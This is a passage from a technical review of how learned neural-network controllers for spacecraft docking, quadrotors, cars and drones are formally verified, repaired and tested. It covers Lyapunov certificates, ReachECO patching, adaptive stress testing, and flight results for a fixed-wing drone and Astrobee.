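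Now suppose the controller has a fault that moves the vehicle 5% further away when it is between 2.0 and 2.1 m from the target. Starting from 4 m, the distances are 3.2, 2.56, 2.048, 2.15, 1.72 and so on, and the vehicle still arrives. But the distance rises once, so |x| is no longer a certificate, and a verifier would return a state such as x = 2.05 as a counterexample.

Engineers could repair the controller or look for another certificate. The number of steps left until arrival would work, because it falls by exactly 1 at each step, even through the fault. This certificate exists for any controller that safely reaches its goal within some fixed number of steps from every starting state. Finding a certificate that a small network can represent is the hard part. The number of steps left jumps between neighbouring states, and nobody can tabulate it for every position and velocity of a spacecraft.

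### Train, check and train again

Mandal and colleagues search for the controller and the certificate together:

1. PPO trains a first controller, with the simplified network, observations and reward from their k-induction study.
2. Gradient descent adjusts the controller and the certificate together until both satisfy the conditions at every training point. This stage uses no reward.
3. Marabou searches all states for a violation.
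4. If it finds one, the program adds several points from the neighbourhood to the training data and returns to step 2, with a learning rate 50 times smaller.
5. If it finds none, the controller and certificate are verified. The time limit for the whole loop is 12 hours.

Computer scientists call this counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. Adding several points near each counterexample makes the networks less likely to correct the error at that state alone and leave it at neighbouring states.

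The quantity that gradient descent reduces in step 2 has a term for each of the first two conditions:

average of max(0, V(x) − β + δ₁) over starting states

+ 10 × average of max(0, V(x⁺) − V(x) + ε + δ₂) over safe states outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β

The second term gets ten times the weight because condition 2 is much harder to satisfy. The study sets β = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁷. The margins δ₁ and δ₂ make the training stricter than the check. With the chosen values, V has to fall by 10⁻⁴ at each training point, a thousand times as much as Marabou requires. This leaves some room for error between the points.

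Training can also reduce the second term without improving the controller, by giving most states a value above β so that condition 2 no longer applies to them. The first term prevents this at the starting states, but only if the data include enough of them, so Mandal and colleagues made sure to include them.

Some researchers stop after step 2 and rely on large amounts of data to make violations rare. This takes less computation and works for more complex vehicles, but it gives no guarantee, since the conditions may fail at states between the samples.

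Safety was the main difficulty for docking. Most controllers trained with PPO alone docked reliably, but their safety varied erratically with network size, so a controller with two layers of 20 neurons might well have broken a safety rule in most runs. Mandal and colleagues chose that size because they wanted the smallest networks for which the loop would finish in reasonable time, and they relied on the loop to make them safe.

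### Fixing some values in advance

The plain method rarely finished. Mandal and colleagues improved it with filtering, which sets the certificate's value by rule where the right answer is obvious. A short program returns −10 if the state is in the goal set and 1.2 if it is in the unsafe set, and runs the network only for other states.

Condition 3 then holds automatically, since α is 1.00001, so the networks do not have to learn it and Marabou does not have to check it. Filtering also makes condition 2 easier to learn. Without filtering, an untrained network may give a goal state a value of 1.5. Steering the deputy into the goal from a state with a value of 0.9 would then appear to make things worse, and training would discourage the move. With the goal's value fixed at −10, entering the goal always counts as progress.

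The verifier now checks a slightly different condition. For every state with V(x) ≤ β that is neither unsafe nor in the goal, the next state must be safe and must either be in the goal or have a value of V at least ε lower.

In the comparison, the deputy started at rest in a square around the chief. It had to reach a square extending 0.35 m from the chief along each axis, at a permitted speed. Exceeding the speed limit or going more than 1 m beyond the starting square counted as unsafe. Each method had five attempts at each size, with the same verifier. The times are averages over the successful attempts.

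| Starting square reaches | Plain certificate | Filtered certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m from the chief | 1 of 5 (3.0 hours) | 5 of 5 (1.4 hours) |
| 2 m | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 (1.9 hours) |
| 3 m | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 (1.8 hours) |
| 4 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 5 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Five attempts are few, but the difference at 2 m is too large to be due to chance. Filtering alone still achieves little, because a deputy 3 m from the chief has almost finished its approach.

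### Handing over from one controller to the next

To cover a larger area, Mandal and colleagues combined several controllers, each with its own certificate. The innermost controller docks from within 3 m. The next one starts from within 5 m and only has to bring the deputy to a state in which the inner certificate is at most β. The inner controller then takes over. Further stages start from 7, 9 and 11 m.

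Suppose the deputy starts at rest 10 m from the chief along the x axis. The outermost controller flies it until the certificate of the 9 m stage drops to 1 or below. The 9 m controller then flies it until the certificate of the 7 m stage drops to 1 or below, and so on. Each stage takes a limited number of steps, so the deputy docks. Every stage also treats at least the original unsafe states as unsafe, so the deputy never breaks the speed limit on the way.

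Each stage was set up for starts at rest, but the deputy is moving when it changes controllers. This causes no problem because condition 2 covers every state with a value of at most β, whether or not the deputy is moving. The result therefore also applies to some starts in motion, but the study does not report how much speed the certificates allow.

The table gives the time for each stage of the 11 m result, excluding the time for any stages inside that stage. The averages again cover only successful attempts.

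| Stage starts within | Successful attempts | Fastest (hours) | Average (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2 of 5 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 5 m | 5 of 5 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 7 m | 5 of 5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 9 m | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 11 m | 5 of 5 | 2.1 | 4.2 |

Mandal and colleagues report a total of about 5.7 hours, which is the sum of the fastest times for each stage. To match it, a team would have to run five attempts at once for every stage and continue with whichever finished first. The average times add up to nearly 11 hours. A team that ran one attempt at a time would also have to expect one or two failures at the first stage, each taking the full 12 hours.

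These times depend heavily on chance. In a separate test, ten attempts to extend a 2 m certificate to 4 m took between 1.6 and 5.8 hours, and the fastest and slowest attempts started from the same 2 m certificate.

Composing certificates in stages made the loop more reliable and let it succeed at larger sizes. A single filtered certificate succeeded in two of five attempts at 3 m and never at 4 m. With a 2 m stage inside it, every attempt at either size succeeded. But adding a stage sometimes slowed the process. The fastest route to 6 m used stages at 3, 4 and 5 m and took 2.7 hours, but took 5.2 hours with another stage at 2 m. Nobody has a rule for choosing the stages, and Mandal and colleagues leave this to future work.

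In flight, the spacecraft also has to carry five controllers and evaluate the certificates on board to determine when to switch, and the thrust may jump at each switch. The last stage starts 11 m from the chief, compared with 150 m in the original docking problem.

### How long "eventually" can be

The proof shows that the deputy docks eventually, but the deadline it implies is very distant. If V ranges over 1 unit outside the goal and falls by only 10⁻⁷ per step, the deputy may take

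1/10⁻⁷ = 10,000,000 steps

At the 1-second timestep that *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* uses for the same spacecraft, this is 116 days. With five stages, the limit could be five times as long. The study does not give the range of V, so the true limit may be longer or shorter.

The controllers are almost certainly far quicker than this. PPO-trained controllers of moderate size docked in 50 to 60 steps on average. The joint training aimed for V to fall by 10⁻⁴ at each sampled point. If Marabou could confirm this larger fall at every point, the deadline for one stage would shrink to 10,000 steps, or under three hours. To guarantee docking within ten minutes, V would have to fall by at least 1/600 of its range at every step. Multiplying V by 1,000 would not help, because its range would grow by the same factor as the fall.

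A fall this small also leaves almost no room for rounding errors, which, as described earlier, are a weak point of such proofs. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so a fall of 10⁻⁷ is less than two rounding steps.

Physical disturbances are a bigger concern because the model leaves them out. Suppose V rises by 1 for each extra metre per second, and a leaking thruster accelerates the deputy at 0.001 m/s². The leak can then raise V by 0.001 every second, ten thousand times the fall that the proof guarantees. The real controller might still work, but the proof would no longer apply.

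A certificate can instead require V to fall by a fixed fraction κ, so that V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ) × V(x), where V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. With κ = 0.1, it falls from 1 to below 0.001 in 66 steps. This version can also allow for disturbances. If they add at most 0.02 to V at each step, then

V(x⁺) ≤ 0.9 × V(x) + 0.02

and V settles at or below 0.02/0.1 = 0.2. The vehicle may never reach the target exactly, but it stays close to it.

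### Larger systems and α,β-CROWN

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to check such conditions with the verifier α,β-CROWN. Engineers write the whole condition, including the controller, the certificate and the equations of motion, as one chain of elementary operations. The condition holds in a box of states if the verifier's linear lower bound for the result is positive throughout the box. If not, the verifier splits the box as before.

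The verifier can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. It usually splits each box along the variable that can change the bound most. Suppose the lower bound is 3 × tilt + 0.5 × height, and the box spans 0.2 radians of tilt and 1 m of height. The tilt can change the bound by 0.6 and the height by 0.5, so the verifier splits the box along the tilt.

Unlike Marabou, α,β-CROWN has linear bounds for square roots, sines, cosines, products and tanh. This matters for aircraft because the direction of a quadrotor's thrust depends on the sine and cosine of its tilt.

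The verifier works on boxes, but a certificate is valid in a region where V is below some level ρ, which is rarely a box. Requiring V to fall everywhere in the surrounding box could make the check fail in a corner that the vehicle never visits. The verifier therefore proves, for every state x in the box, that either V(x) ≥ ρ, or V falls by the required fraction and the next state is still in the box. Every start with V below ρ then leads to the target, so the certified region is part of the region of attraction, the full set of starts that lead there.

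Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, verified a learned controller that makes a quadrotor hover. The quadrotor can move only in a vertical plane, which gives it six state variables instead of the usual twelve. They first trained a network to imitate the equations of motion, so their proof applies to that network, not the equations themselves. In 10,000 simulations with the original equations, the learned controller succeeded in all 8,078 cases where a standard linear controller did, and in some where the linear controller failed.

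Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) returned to the planar quadrotor in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*. When they required V to decrease everywhere in the box, a search could always find counterexamples during training. After dropping this requirement, they certified one controller that receives the full state and another that estimates it from six lidar beams. They describe the lidar result as the first formal neural certificate for a quadrotor without direct access to its state.

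*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains on the verifier's bounds for whole boxes of states instead of relying on individual counterexamples. On that lidar problem, this cut verification time by a factor of more than 11 and made the certified region 164 times larger.

The choice of training points matters too. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), the final region of attraction for a pole balanced on a cart filled less than 1% of the box used for training, so nearly all random points would have fallen outside it. Their method draws points from both sides of the region's estimated edge and enlarges the box as simulated runs succeed from further away. It starts to remove counterexamples only after this stage. The resulting regions were between 5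 and 150,000 times as large as those from earlier methods. For the systems they could formally verify, α,β-CROWN was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal, an older general-purpose solver.

These quadrotor certificates cover six state variables, compared with four for docking, and the motion is more complicated. In the ARCH-COMP competition, reachability tools verified a quadrotor with all twelve state variables, but only for five seconds of flight. A Lyapunov certificate has no time limit, so it is more useful for a vehicle that has to hover for an hour.

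### Certificates that allow for disturbances

Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, certify a controller for a vehicle that does not quite match its model. They test the method on a pendulum that a weak motor has to hold upright. In one experiment, an unknown torque of up to 10% of the motor's maximum disturbs the pendulum. In the other, the motor's real torque may differ from the commanded torque by up to 25%.

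Gradient descent searches for the states and disturbances that most violate the conditions, and training reduces those violations. α,β-CROWN does the final check. The table shows the area of the certified region, in units of angle times rate of rotation.

| | Unknown torque | Inaccurate motor |
|---|---|---|
| Older method, original controller | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| α,β-CROWN, original controller and certificate | 8.2 | 6.0 |
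| Certificate trained, controller unchanged | 10.8 | 7.1 |
| Controller and certificate trained together | 12.5 | 8.1 |
| Time for the last row (minutes) | 32 | 115 |

Most of the improvement came from the verifier. In the first experiment, α,β-CROWN certified a region 51 times as large as the older method's without any training, because it analyses the equations directly instead of replacing them with looser quadratic bounds. Training the controller along with the certificate enlarged the region by only 14–16% over training the certificate alone. The controller, designed by conventional methods, was already good, so there was less to gain than with the docking controllers.

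The certificate for the first experiment also limits how much the disturbance can affect the pendulum over time, but this limit is very loose. Under a constant torque of the maximum size, it would allow a typical error of 7.5, combining the angle in radians and the angular velocity in radians per second. An angle of 7.5 radians is more than a full turn. The guarantee that the pendulum never leaves the certified region is more useful. Junnarkar and colleagues tested the method only on this pendulum, which has two state variables, with a controller that has two more.

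## Training on sets of states, and repairing a controller that fails

When a proof fails, the certificate method of Mandal and colleagues adds points near the counterexample to the training data and retrains both networks. Engineers can also use verification to decide how finely a controller should distinguish between states, to keep its range of possible commands small during training, or to find the few commands in a finished controller that must change.

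### One command for each cell

A conventional network can output a different command at every point of a grid cell, and a verifier has to bound them all. Trainify, a training framework from 2022, avoids this by giving the network the boundaries of the cell instead of the exact state. For example, if a cell covers distances of 10 to 11 m from the chief and closing speeds of 0.1 to 0.2 m/s, the network receives the numbers 10, 11, 0.1 and 0.2 and returns one command for the whole cell. As Kresse and colleagues point out, the network itself then doesn't need to be verified. A program instead runs it once per cell and records the command.

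The program then computes where the vehicle could be one step later. If the deputy coasts for a second, it ends up 9.8 to 10.9 m from the chief. This range overlaps two cells, so the program draws an arrow to each. The result is a finite graph, which a standard tool called a model checker can test for safety and liveness properties.

Trainify starts training with large cells. When a property fails, it splits the cells where the failure occurred and continues training on the finer grid, repeating this until every property holds. It does not check whether the vehicle could really fail in those cells, so some splits respond to failures that exist only in the over-approximation.

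In the coasting example, one arrow leads from the cell back to itself. Mandal and colleagues also had trouble with such arrows, because a path that follows one forever never reaches the chief. Splitting the cell by distance removes the arrow once the pieces are narrower than 0.1 m, the shortest distance the deputy covers in a second. If the cell also contains states in which the deputy is moving away, splitting by distance may never remove the arrow. Trainify splits only along the variables that the property mentions, so it might have trouble proving that a deputy docks.

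Trainify's developers tested it on six standard control tasks, none involving flight. Trainify proved that the property held in all 16 combinations of network and property. For conventionally trained networks, a reachability tool proved eight combinations, could not decide two and did not support the other six. Simulations found violations in three of the eight combinations that the tool did not prove.

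The time Trainify takes to check a property hardly depends on the size of the network. In a task where a car has to climb a hill, increasing the hidden layers from 16 to 200 neurons raised Trainify's checking time from 27 to 29 seconds, while the reachability tool's rose from 46 to 3,709 seconds. The number of cells affects Trainify's time much more. Trainify took nearly an hour to check one property of a pole balanced on a cart, and a spacecraft with six or twelve state variables would need far more cells than the pole.

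*Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) presents a rival framework that analyses the network and uses the results to guide training. It needed fewer training steps than Trainify on most tasks, but according to the paper, Trainify should be faster at verification.

### Keeping the range of commands small

Engineers can also keep an ordinary network and train it so that its outputs are easier to bound. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Wendl, Koller and colleagues assume that each measurement may be wrong by up to ε. At every training step, they compute a set that contains every command the network could give for measurements within that error.

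They describe each set as a zonotope, which consists of a centre c and several directions g:

x = c + g₁β₁ + g₂β₂ + …, with every β between −1 and 1

Each β stands for one source of uncertainty. If the same β raises the output of one neuron and lowers that of another, the two effects cancel when a later neuron adds them, but plain intervals miss this because they don't track which sources of uncertainty the neurons share.

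The training algorithm is deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). Like SAC, it trains a critic to predict returns, but its policy gives one definite command for each state. In the simpler of two versions, and for a single command, the policy trains to

maximise Q(s, c) − (η/ε) × ln(width of the command set)

where Q is the critic's prediction for the command at the centre of the set, and η sets the importance of a narrow range. Because of the logarithm, halving the width always brings the same gain, whether the range is wide or already narrow.

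A narrow range helps the verifier, because errors from loose bounds build up over many steps. But the penalty can make a controller sluggish. If a linear controller brakes at k times the speed error, and the measured speed may be wrong by 0.01 m/s, its command can vary by 0.01k either way. Training can narrow this range only by lowering k, which makes the controller slower to correct a real error.

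Wendl and colleagues tested networks with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons on four tasks: a quadrotor that moves only up and down, a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, an inverted pendulum, and a vehicle that steers past an obstacle. They judged each controller by its verified performance, a lower bound on the return under the worst possible measurement errors.

With set-based training, the verifier could handle measurement errors up to nine times larger than without it. On the altitude task, the controller was trained with errors of 0.1 and remained verifiably stable with errors of 0.15. But it climbed more slowly and reached its target later than a conventionally trained controller, and its verified performance was worse when errors were small.

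The next table gives the time that four verification tools needed for the obstacle task.

| Tool | Conventional training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423 s | 2 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 130 s | 21 s |
| JuliaReach | not verified | 4 s |
| NNV | not verified | 1,903 s |

Only CORA uses the same software as the training, so the benefit does not depend on one way of computing sets. Training the altitude controller took about 75% longer than usual. The second version, which also passes sets through the critic, took five times as long as usual.

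Wendl and colleagues also trained controllers against adversaries that choose the worst measurement errors they can find. These controllers withstood the kind of attack used in training, but their verified performance was no better than that of conventionally trained controllers. The airplane controllers of Marquis and colleagues may have the same limitation.

Engineers still have to verify a controller after set-based training, because the training itself does not prove anything about it. The tools cannot yet handle many of the complex simulated vehicles that researchers use for DRL.

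### Why the last unsafe command may be the wrong one to change

When a finished controller fails verification, replacing the command that leads directly to an unsafe state can come too late to avoid that state, as a braking task from Kresse and colleagues shows.

A car approaches another from behind, and the car in front drives at constant speed. The rear car's controller issues a command every 0.1 seconds and can change the closing speed at up to 100 m/s², about ten times the acceleration of gravity and far more than a real car can achieve. The rear car is 5.8 m behind and closing at 30 m/s.

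| Time | Never brakes | Brakes from 0.1 s | Brakes from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5.8 m | 5.8 m | 5.8 m |
| 0.1 s | 2.8 m | 2.8 m | 3.3 m |
| 0.2 s | collision | 0.3 m, closing at 20 m/s | 1.8 m |
| 0.3 s | | collision | 1.3 m, no longer closing |

The last unsafe command comes at 0.1 seconds. Replacing it with full braking only delays the collision, because the car needs 30²/(2 × 100) = 4.5 m to stop closing the gap and has only 2.8 m. The controller has to change its first command, which looks harmless because the cars are still 2.8 m apart after it.

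Retraining could in principle correct the earlier command. Boetius and Leue (2024) list the usual ways to remove counterexamples from a network, which include adding them to the training data, using constrained optimisation and using specialised architectures. But each weight in a conventional network affects the commands in many states, so correcting one state can introduce a failure in another. The next round of training may then undo the first correction, and Kresse and colleagues note that this process is not guaranteed to end.

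### From a failed proof to a local patch

Kresse and colleagues instead propose ReachECO, which repairs controllers that issue a fixed command in each cell, as described earlier. It starts with forward reachability analysis, representing sets of states as boxes.

In the braking example, the box around 2.8 m fails because the controller's command there leads to a collision. ReachECO finds that braking keeps the car safe for one step, so it switches the command to braking and continues. At the next step, the box around 0.3 m fails, and no command helps. ReachECO marks this box as lost so that later searches can avoid it.

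The search then goes back to the box around 2.8 m and looks for commands that keep the car safe for two steps. There are none, so it goes back to the box around 5.8 m and finds that braking three times keeps the car safe for three steps. Because the boxes over-approximate the motion, one command can lead to several boxes at the next step, and the search has to find a safe command for each of them.

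Two repairs may conflict, because all states in a cell share one command. In docking, one failing box might require the deputy to thrust left in a certain cell, while another requires it to thrust right in the same cell. ReachECO therefore keeps every safe continuation it finds. A solver then chooses one command per cell that satisfies all the repairs and stays close to the original controller. If no such choice exists, ReachECO moves some of the conflicting repairs to an earlier step. It fails only when the conflict reaches back to the starting states.

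A repair also changes where the vehicle goes next. ReachECO therefore repeats the forward analysis from the first step that the change could affect, and repairs any new failures in the same way.

The last stage turns the changes into a circuit. The original controller is itself a Boolean circuit, built from small tables that each map six bits to one. It first compares every measurement with a series of thresholds. With thresholds at 2, 4 and 6 m, for example, a distance of 5 m gives the bits 1, 1, 0. The cell from 4 to 6 m is the only one where the second bit is 1 and the third is 0, so a simple gate can recognise it. The patch uses such gates to look up a correction:

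new command = original command + correction for this cell

The correction is zero in every cell that ReachECO did not repair, so the controller's behaviour there does not change. The circuit uses no floating-point arithmetic, so rounding cannot make its commands differ between processors, as it can with a conventional network.

### How repair compared with retraining

Kresse and colleagues trained five circuit controllers for the braking task. Before repair, each controller caused a collision in 12% to 33% of its 1,000 simulated runs. After repair, ReachECO proved all five safe for unlimited time. Their average reward also rose from 2,434 to 3,861, because they avoided the heavy penalty for collisions.

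The table compares ReachECO with other repair methods. Some of the methods received the stopping-distance formula, which identifies every state from which a collision is unavoidable.

| Method | Given the formula | Proved safe | Time (s) | States with a changed command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | yes | yes | 2 | 8% |
| Retraining, circuit controller | yes | yes | 25 | 97% |
| Retraining, conventional network | yes | yes | 1,760 | 48% |
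| Local patches, conventional network | yes | no | 88 | 1% |
| ReachECO | no | yes | 19 | 13% |
| Retraining, conventional network | no | no | 47 | 41% |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison because both methods started from the same type of controller. Retraining changed nearly every command, and its average change was nine times as large as the other method's. The local patches for a conventional network changed the fewest commands, partly because that network was already safer. But the verifier could not process the patched network, so there is no proof that the patches worked.

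The last row supports the warning about retraining. Five attempts to improve a network with a reward based on STL all failed to eliminate collisions in simulation, and some made the reward much worse.

Without the formula, ReachECO had to find the lost states itself, and for longer distances it had to look more than ten steps ahead. Storing lost boxes reduced the average time from 163 to 29 seconds in a smaller version of the task.

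### Docking results

For docking, Kresse and colleagues trained three circuit controllers with PPO. The proof had to cover starting positions 70 to 120 m from the chief along each axis and starting speeds of up to 0.28 m/s along each axis. This region contains the one on which the tools in the ARCH-COMP competition failed. The deputy also had to obey the limit until it reached the docking region, rather than for only 40 seconds.

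| | Controller 1 | Controller 2 | Controller 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe runs before repair, from the proof's starting region | 100% | 100% | 75.9% |
| Safe runs before repair, from a circle 130 m away | 100% | 95.6% | 96.0% |
| Cells changed | 5 | 0 | 3,309 |
| Reward before repair | 3.066 | 2.994 | 3.003 |
| Reward after repair | 3.066 | 2.994 | 3.060 |
| Time for repair and proof (hours) | 0.25 | 0.38 | 1.09 |

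ReachECO proved all three controllers safe, with no loss of reward. The analysis ran for more than 850 one-second steps, until every set of states had reached the docking region, so it also shows that the deputy docks within minutes. The certificates of Mandal and colleagues implied only that it would dock within months.

Controller 2 needed no repair and controller 1 needed almost none, so much of the success comes from the type of controller. The result does not solve the competition's own problem, because that problem concerns a particular tanh network, which ReachECO cannot analyse.

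The safety proof for Controller 2 covers only the chosen starting region. ReachECO left the controller unchanged, so it still breaks a safety rule in about 4% of runs that start on the 130 m circle.

ReachECO changed 3,309 cells of controller 3, or roughly one in 200,000, since 161 thresholds for each of four variables give about 690 million cells. Most of the changed cells are close to the docking region. The patch is still nearly as large as the original controller, with about 6,400 lookup tables compared to about 6,900. A simpler patch that corrects every risky cell, whether or not the deputy can reach it, would need at least 120,000 lookup tables.

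ReachECO had to go back to an earlier step only 21 times in the docking task, which is consistent with the deputy's ample thrust. Looking ahead matters more for vehicles with less control margin. In a third task, steering a simulated car around two obstacles, ReachECO searched two or three steps ahead 95 times.

The car had no accidents in 1,000 simulated runs, but the proof failed until ReachECO changed 39 cells. The simulated runs hardly ever entered some of these cells. The cells may contain rare failures that the simulations missed, or the verifier's bounds may have been too loose. Kresse and colleagues cannot tell which, so the controller may already have been safe in some of the cells that ReachECO changed.

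### What the guarantees promise

Kresse and colleagues prove three results about ReachECO. One is soundness, which means that any controller it returns is safe from every state in the starting region. The guarantee lasts for the number of steps analysed, or forever if the analysis reaches a step that adds no new states. The guarantee depends on the equations of motion and on correct bounds for the motion between commands. Kresse and colleagues disclose that generative AI tools helped to derive these bounds and write the proofs, and that they checked this work themselves.

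ReachECO always terminates, either with a repaired controller or with the answer "unknown". The proof relies on the finite number of cells and commands, which allows only finitely many controllers. Each failure adds a requirement that the current controller violates, which rules that controller out. But the number of controllers can be very large, so the theorem does not guarantee an answer in a useful time.

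Relative completeness means that ReachECO finds a repair if one exists among controllers that use the same cells and commands and that the verifier's bounds can prove safe. This guarantee also requires the search to try every relevant command. In docking, it tried only the command of a backup controller that flies towards the chief at 0.15 m/s, so it could have missed a repair that needed a different command.

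No method can be complete for all neural controllers without such conditions. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves that no program can always determine whether a vehicle with a ReLU controller will reach a given set of states. This holds even for trivial equations of motion and networks with only three inputs and outputs, because a network that repeatedly receives its own outputs can simulate a simple computer.

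The main practical restriction is that the controller must be constant within each cell. Engineers could round the inputs of an existing network, as Bak and Tran did with ACAS Xu, but they would then have to test the rounded version as a new controller. The tasks so far have at most four state variables, and none includes disturbances or sensor errors. Sensor errors could be a particular problem for local patches, because the circuit does not apply the correction if a deputy is in a repaired cell but its sensors place it in the next one.

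## What testing in simulation and in flight has shown

Proofs about learned controllers apply to mathematical models, so far mostly ones much simpler than an aircraft, so most of the evidence about these controllers comes from tests. Engineers can run millions of tests in simulation but only a few in flight, where the vehicle is exposed to the real effects that simulators leave out.

### How much a clean record proves

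Suppose a controller fails in a fraction p of all trials. The chance that N independent trials all succeed is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e⁻ᵖᴺ

If p is so large that this chance is below 5%, a clean record rules out that value of p with 95% confidence. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, the failure rate must be below about

3/N

The docking simulations had N = 4,000, which gives the earlier bound of about 1 in 1,300, or 7.5 in 10,000. A single failure would have raised the bound to about 4.7/N, or 12 in 10,000.

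This is far from the aviation standard of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To demonstrate that rate by testing alone, engineers would need about three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure, which would take a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night about 340 years.

If 10,000 copies of a simulator each ran 100 times faster than real time, they could complete about 3 billion flight hours in four months. But the result would apply only to the simulated aircraft in simulated weather. No amount of simulation would reveal a fault that the simulator leaves out, even one that causes the real aircraft to fail every 1,000 hours.

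The trials also have to be independent and resemble the conditions of actual use. A hundred flights on one calm afternoon provide almost no evidence about gusts. Retraining can change every weight in a network, so the count of trials has to start again from zero afterward.

### Searching for likely failures

Random simulations of a good controller rarely produce a failure, so adaptive stress testing searches for failures instead. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) describe an algorithm that controls everything in the simulation otherwise left to chance, such as gusts, sensor noise and the behaviour of other aircraft. The algorithm looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure.

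The likelihood of a failure matters because nearly every system fails if the circumstances are contrived enough. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into our lane at the last moment. No driver could avoid the collision, so finding it doesn't help improve the car.

The search also uses reinforcement learning, but the controller stays fixed and the algorithm learns to choose the disturbances. At each step, its reward is the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose, and it receives a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. Adding these logarithms gives the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so the failure with the highest total is the most likely one. A crash that requires one one-in-a-thousand gust scores −6.9, while a crash that requires ten one-in-ten gusts in a row scores −23. The adversary that Marquis and colleagues used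 to train airplane controllers also chose disturbances, but it could choose any within fixed limits, however unlikely.

Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible sequences and mostly explores the branches that have scored well. It doesn't require knowledge of how the simulator works. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a version for collision avoidance in which the search picks only the seeds for the simulator's random number generators. This would work just as well for a neural network of any size, and engineers can replay a failure by reusing its seeds.

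The main aviation example is ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. While the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it, Lee and colleagues tested several prototypes in simulated encounters between two or three aircraft. They searched for the most likely near mid-air collisions and reported their findings to the development team, which used them to guide the design and assess the risk.

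Researchers ran ACAS X alongside TCAS, the older system it was to replace, and searched for encounters in which only ACAS X failed. Comparing a flight controller's old and retrained networks in the same way could reveal situations that only the old one handles.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that finding no failures does not prove safety. The search also judges how likely a failure is from assumed probabilities, which may be wrong. If the simulator treats strong gusts as rarer than they are, the search will rank the resulting failures too low.

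According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), flight tests during development cover a small number of scripted encounters in which the aircraft can always stay safely apart. Engineers therefore test the encounters most likely to end in a collision only in simulation.

### A drone that oscillated only in the air

Field experiments by Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (2021), reported in *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs*, show how much a simulator can miss. The team used SAC to train a network to control the roll and pitch of a 3.8 kg drone. Fifty times a second, the network set the angles of two elevons, control surfaces that move together to pitch the drone and in opposite directions to roll it. A human pilot flew the take-offs and landings and could take over from the network at any time.

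The simulator used an aerodynamic model based mainly on wind tunnel tests. To check the model, Bøhn and colleagues moved the drone's elevons rapidly back and forth for 15 seconds in flight and compared the measured forces and moments with its predictions. The differences were large, especially in the moment that pitches the nose up or down.

In the first flights, the drone oscillated so badly that Bøhn and colleagues had to halve the network's commands to keep it in the air. These oscillations had not appeared in the simulator. They first suspected that the simulator's model overestimated how strongly the air damps pitching motion. They cut the damping in the model to a tenth and retrained the network, which helped only a little.

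They then took a controller trained with a delay of 10 milliseconds between command and movement, their estimate for the real drone, and simulated it with longer delays. Similar oscillations appeared. A delayed correction arrives after the drone's motion has changed, and if the delay is long enough, the corrections amplify the oscillation instead of damping it. A controller trained with a delay of 100 milliseconds flew almost without oscillating.

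Bøhn and colleagues believe the real delay is much shorter than 100 milliseconds, so the longer delay may have worked by making the controller more tolerant of errors in general. The original cause therefore remains somewhat uncertain.

Two smaller problems also appeared only in flight:

- **Uneven roll.** The drone rolled more slowly to the left than to the right. The simulator had overestimated the twisting effect of the propeller, and the network had learned to counteract it. A new controller trained without this effect rolled more evenly in a brief test.
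- **A constant offset.** The drone settled slightly away from its target angles. The network received the accumulated error as an input, as a PID controller does, but it had not learned to use it in a way that worked on the real drone. Several changes to the training reduced the offset without eliminating it. The team finally measured it and adjusted the targets to compensate.

Both problems appeared even though the team had varied the model's physical parameters during training, as Ferede and colleagues did for their racing quadcopters.

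After these changes, the network performed about as well as the drone's standard PID autopilot, even in an average wind of 12.5 m/s, about 70% of the drone's cruising speed. The comparison is only approximate because the gusts differed between flights and the team replaced a damaged wing after the PID flights, so the two controllers flew slightly different aircraft.

Bøhn and colleagues also examined the network by changing one input at a time around level flight. It responded to pitch errors about three times as strongly as the PID controller. Unlike the PID controller, it had not learned to move the elevons less at higher airspeeds, where they have more effect. The check covers only small departures from one flight condition.

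In another test, a controller trained on only three minutes of simulated flight kept the drone in the air and followed all but the most aggressive commands. A successful flight alone is therefore weak evidence that a controller is reliable.

### Astrobee on the space station

Astrobee is a cube-shaped robot, about 30 cm across, that uses electric fans to fly around inside the International Space Station. On 27 May 2025, a team from the US Naval Research Laboratory flew it using a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. To the team's knowledge, this was the first time reinforcement learning had controlled a free-flying robot in space (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025, *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing*). The network commanded three forces and three torques, which Astrobee's existing software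 converted into fan commands.

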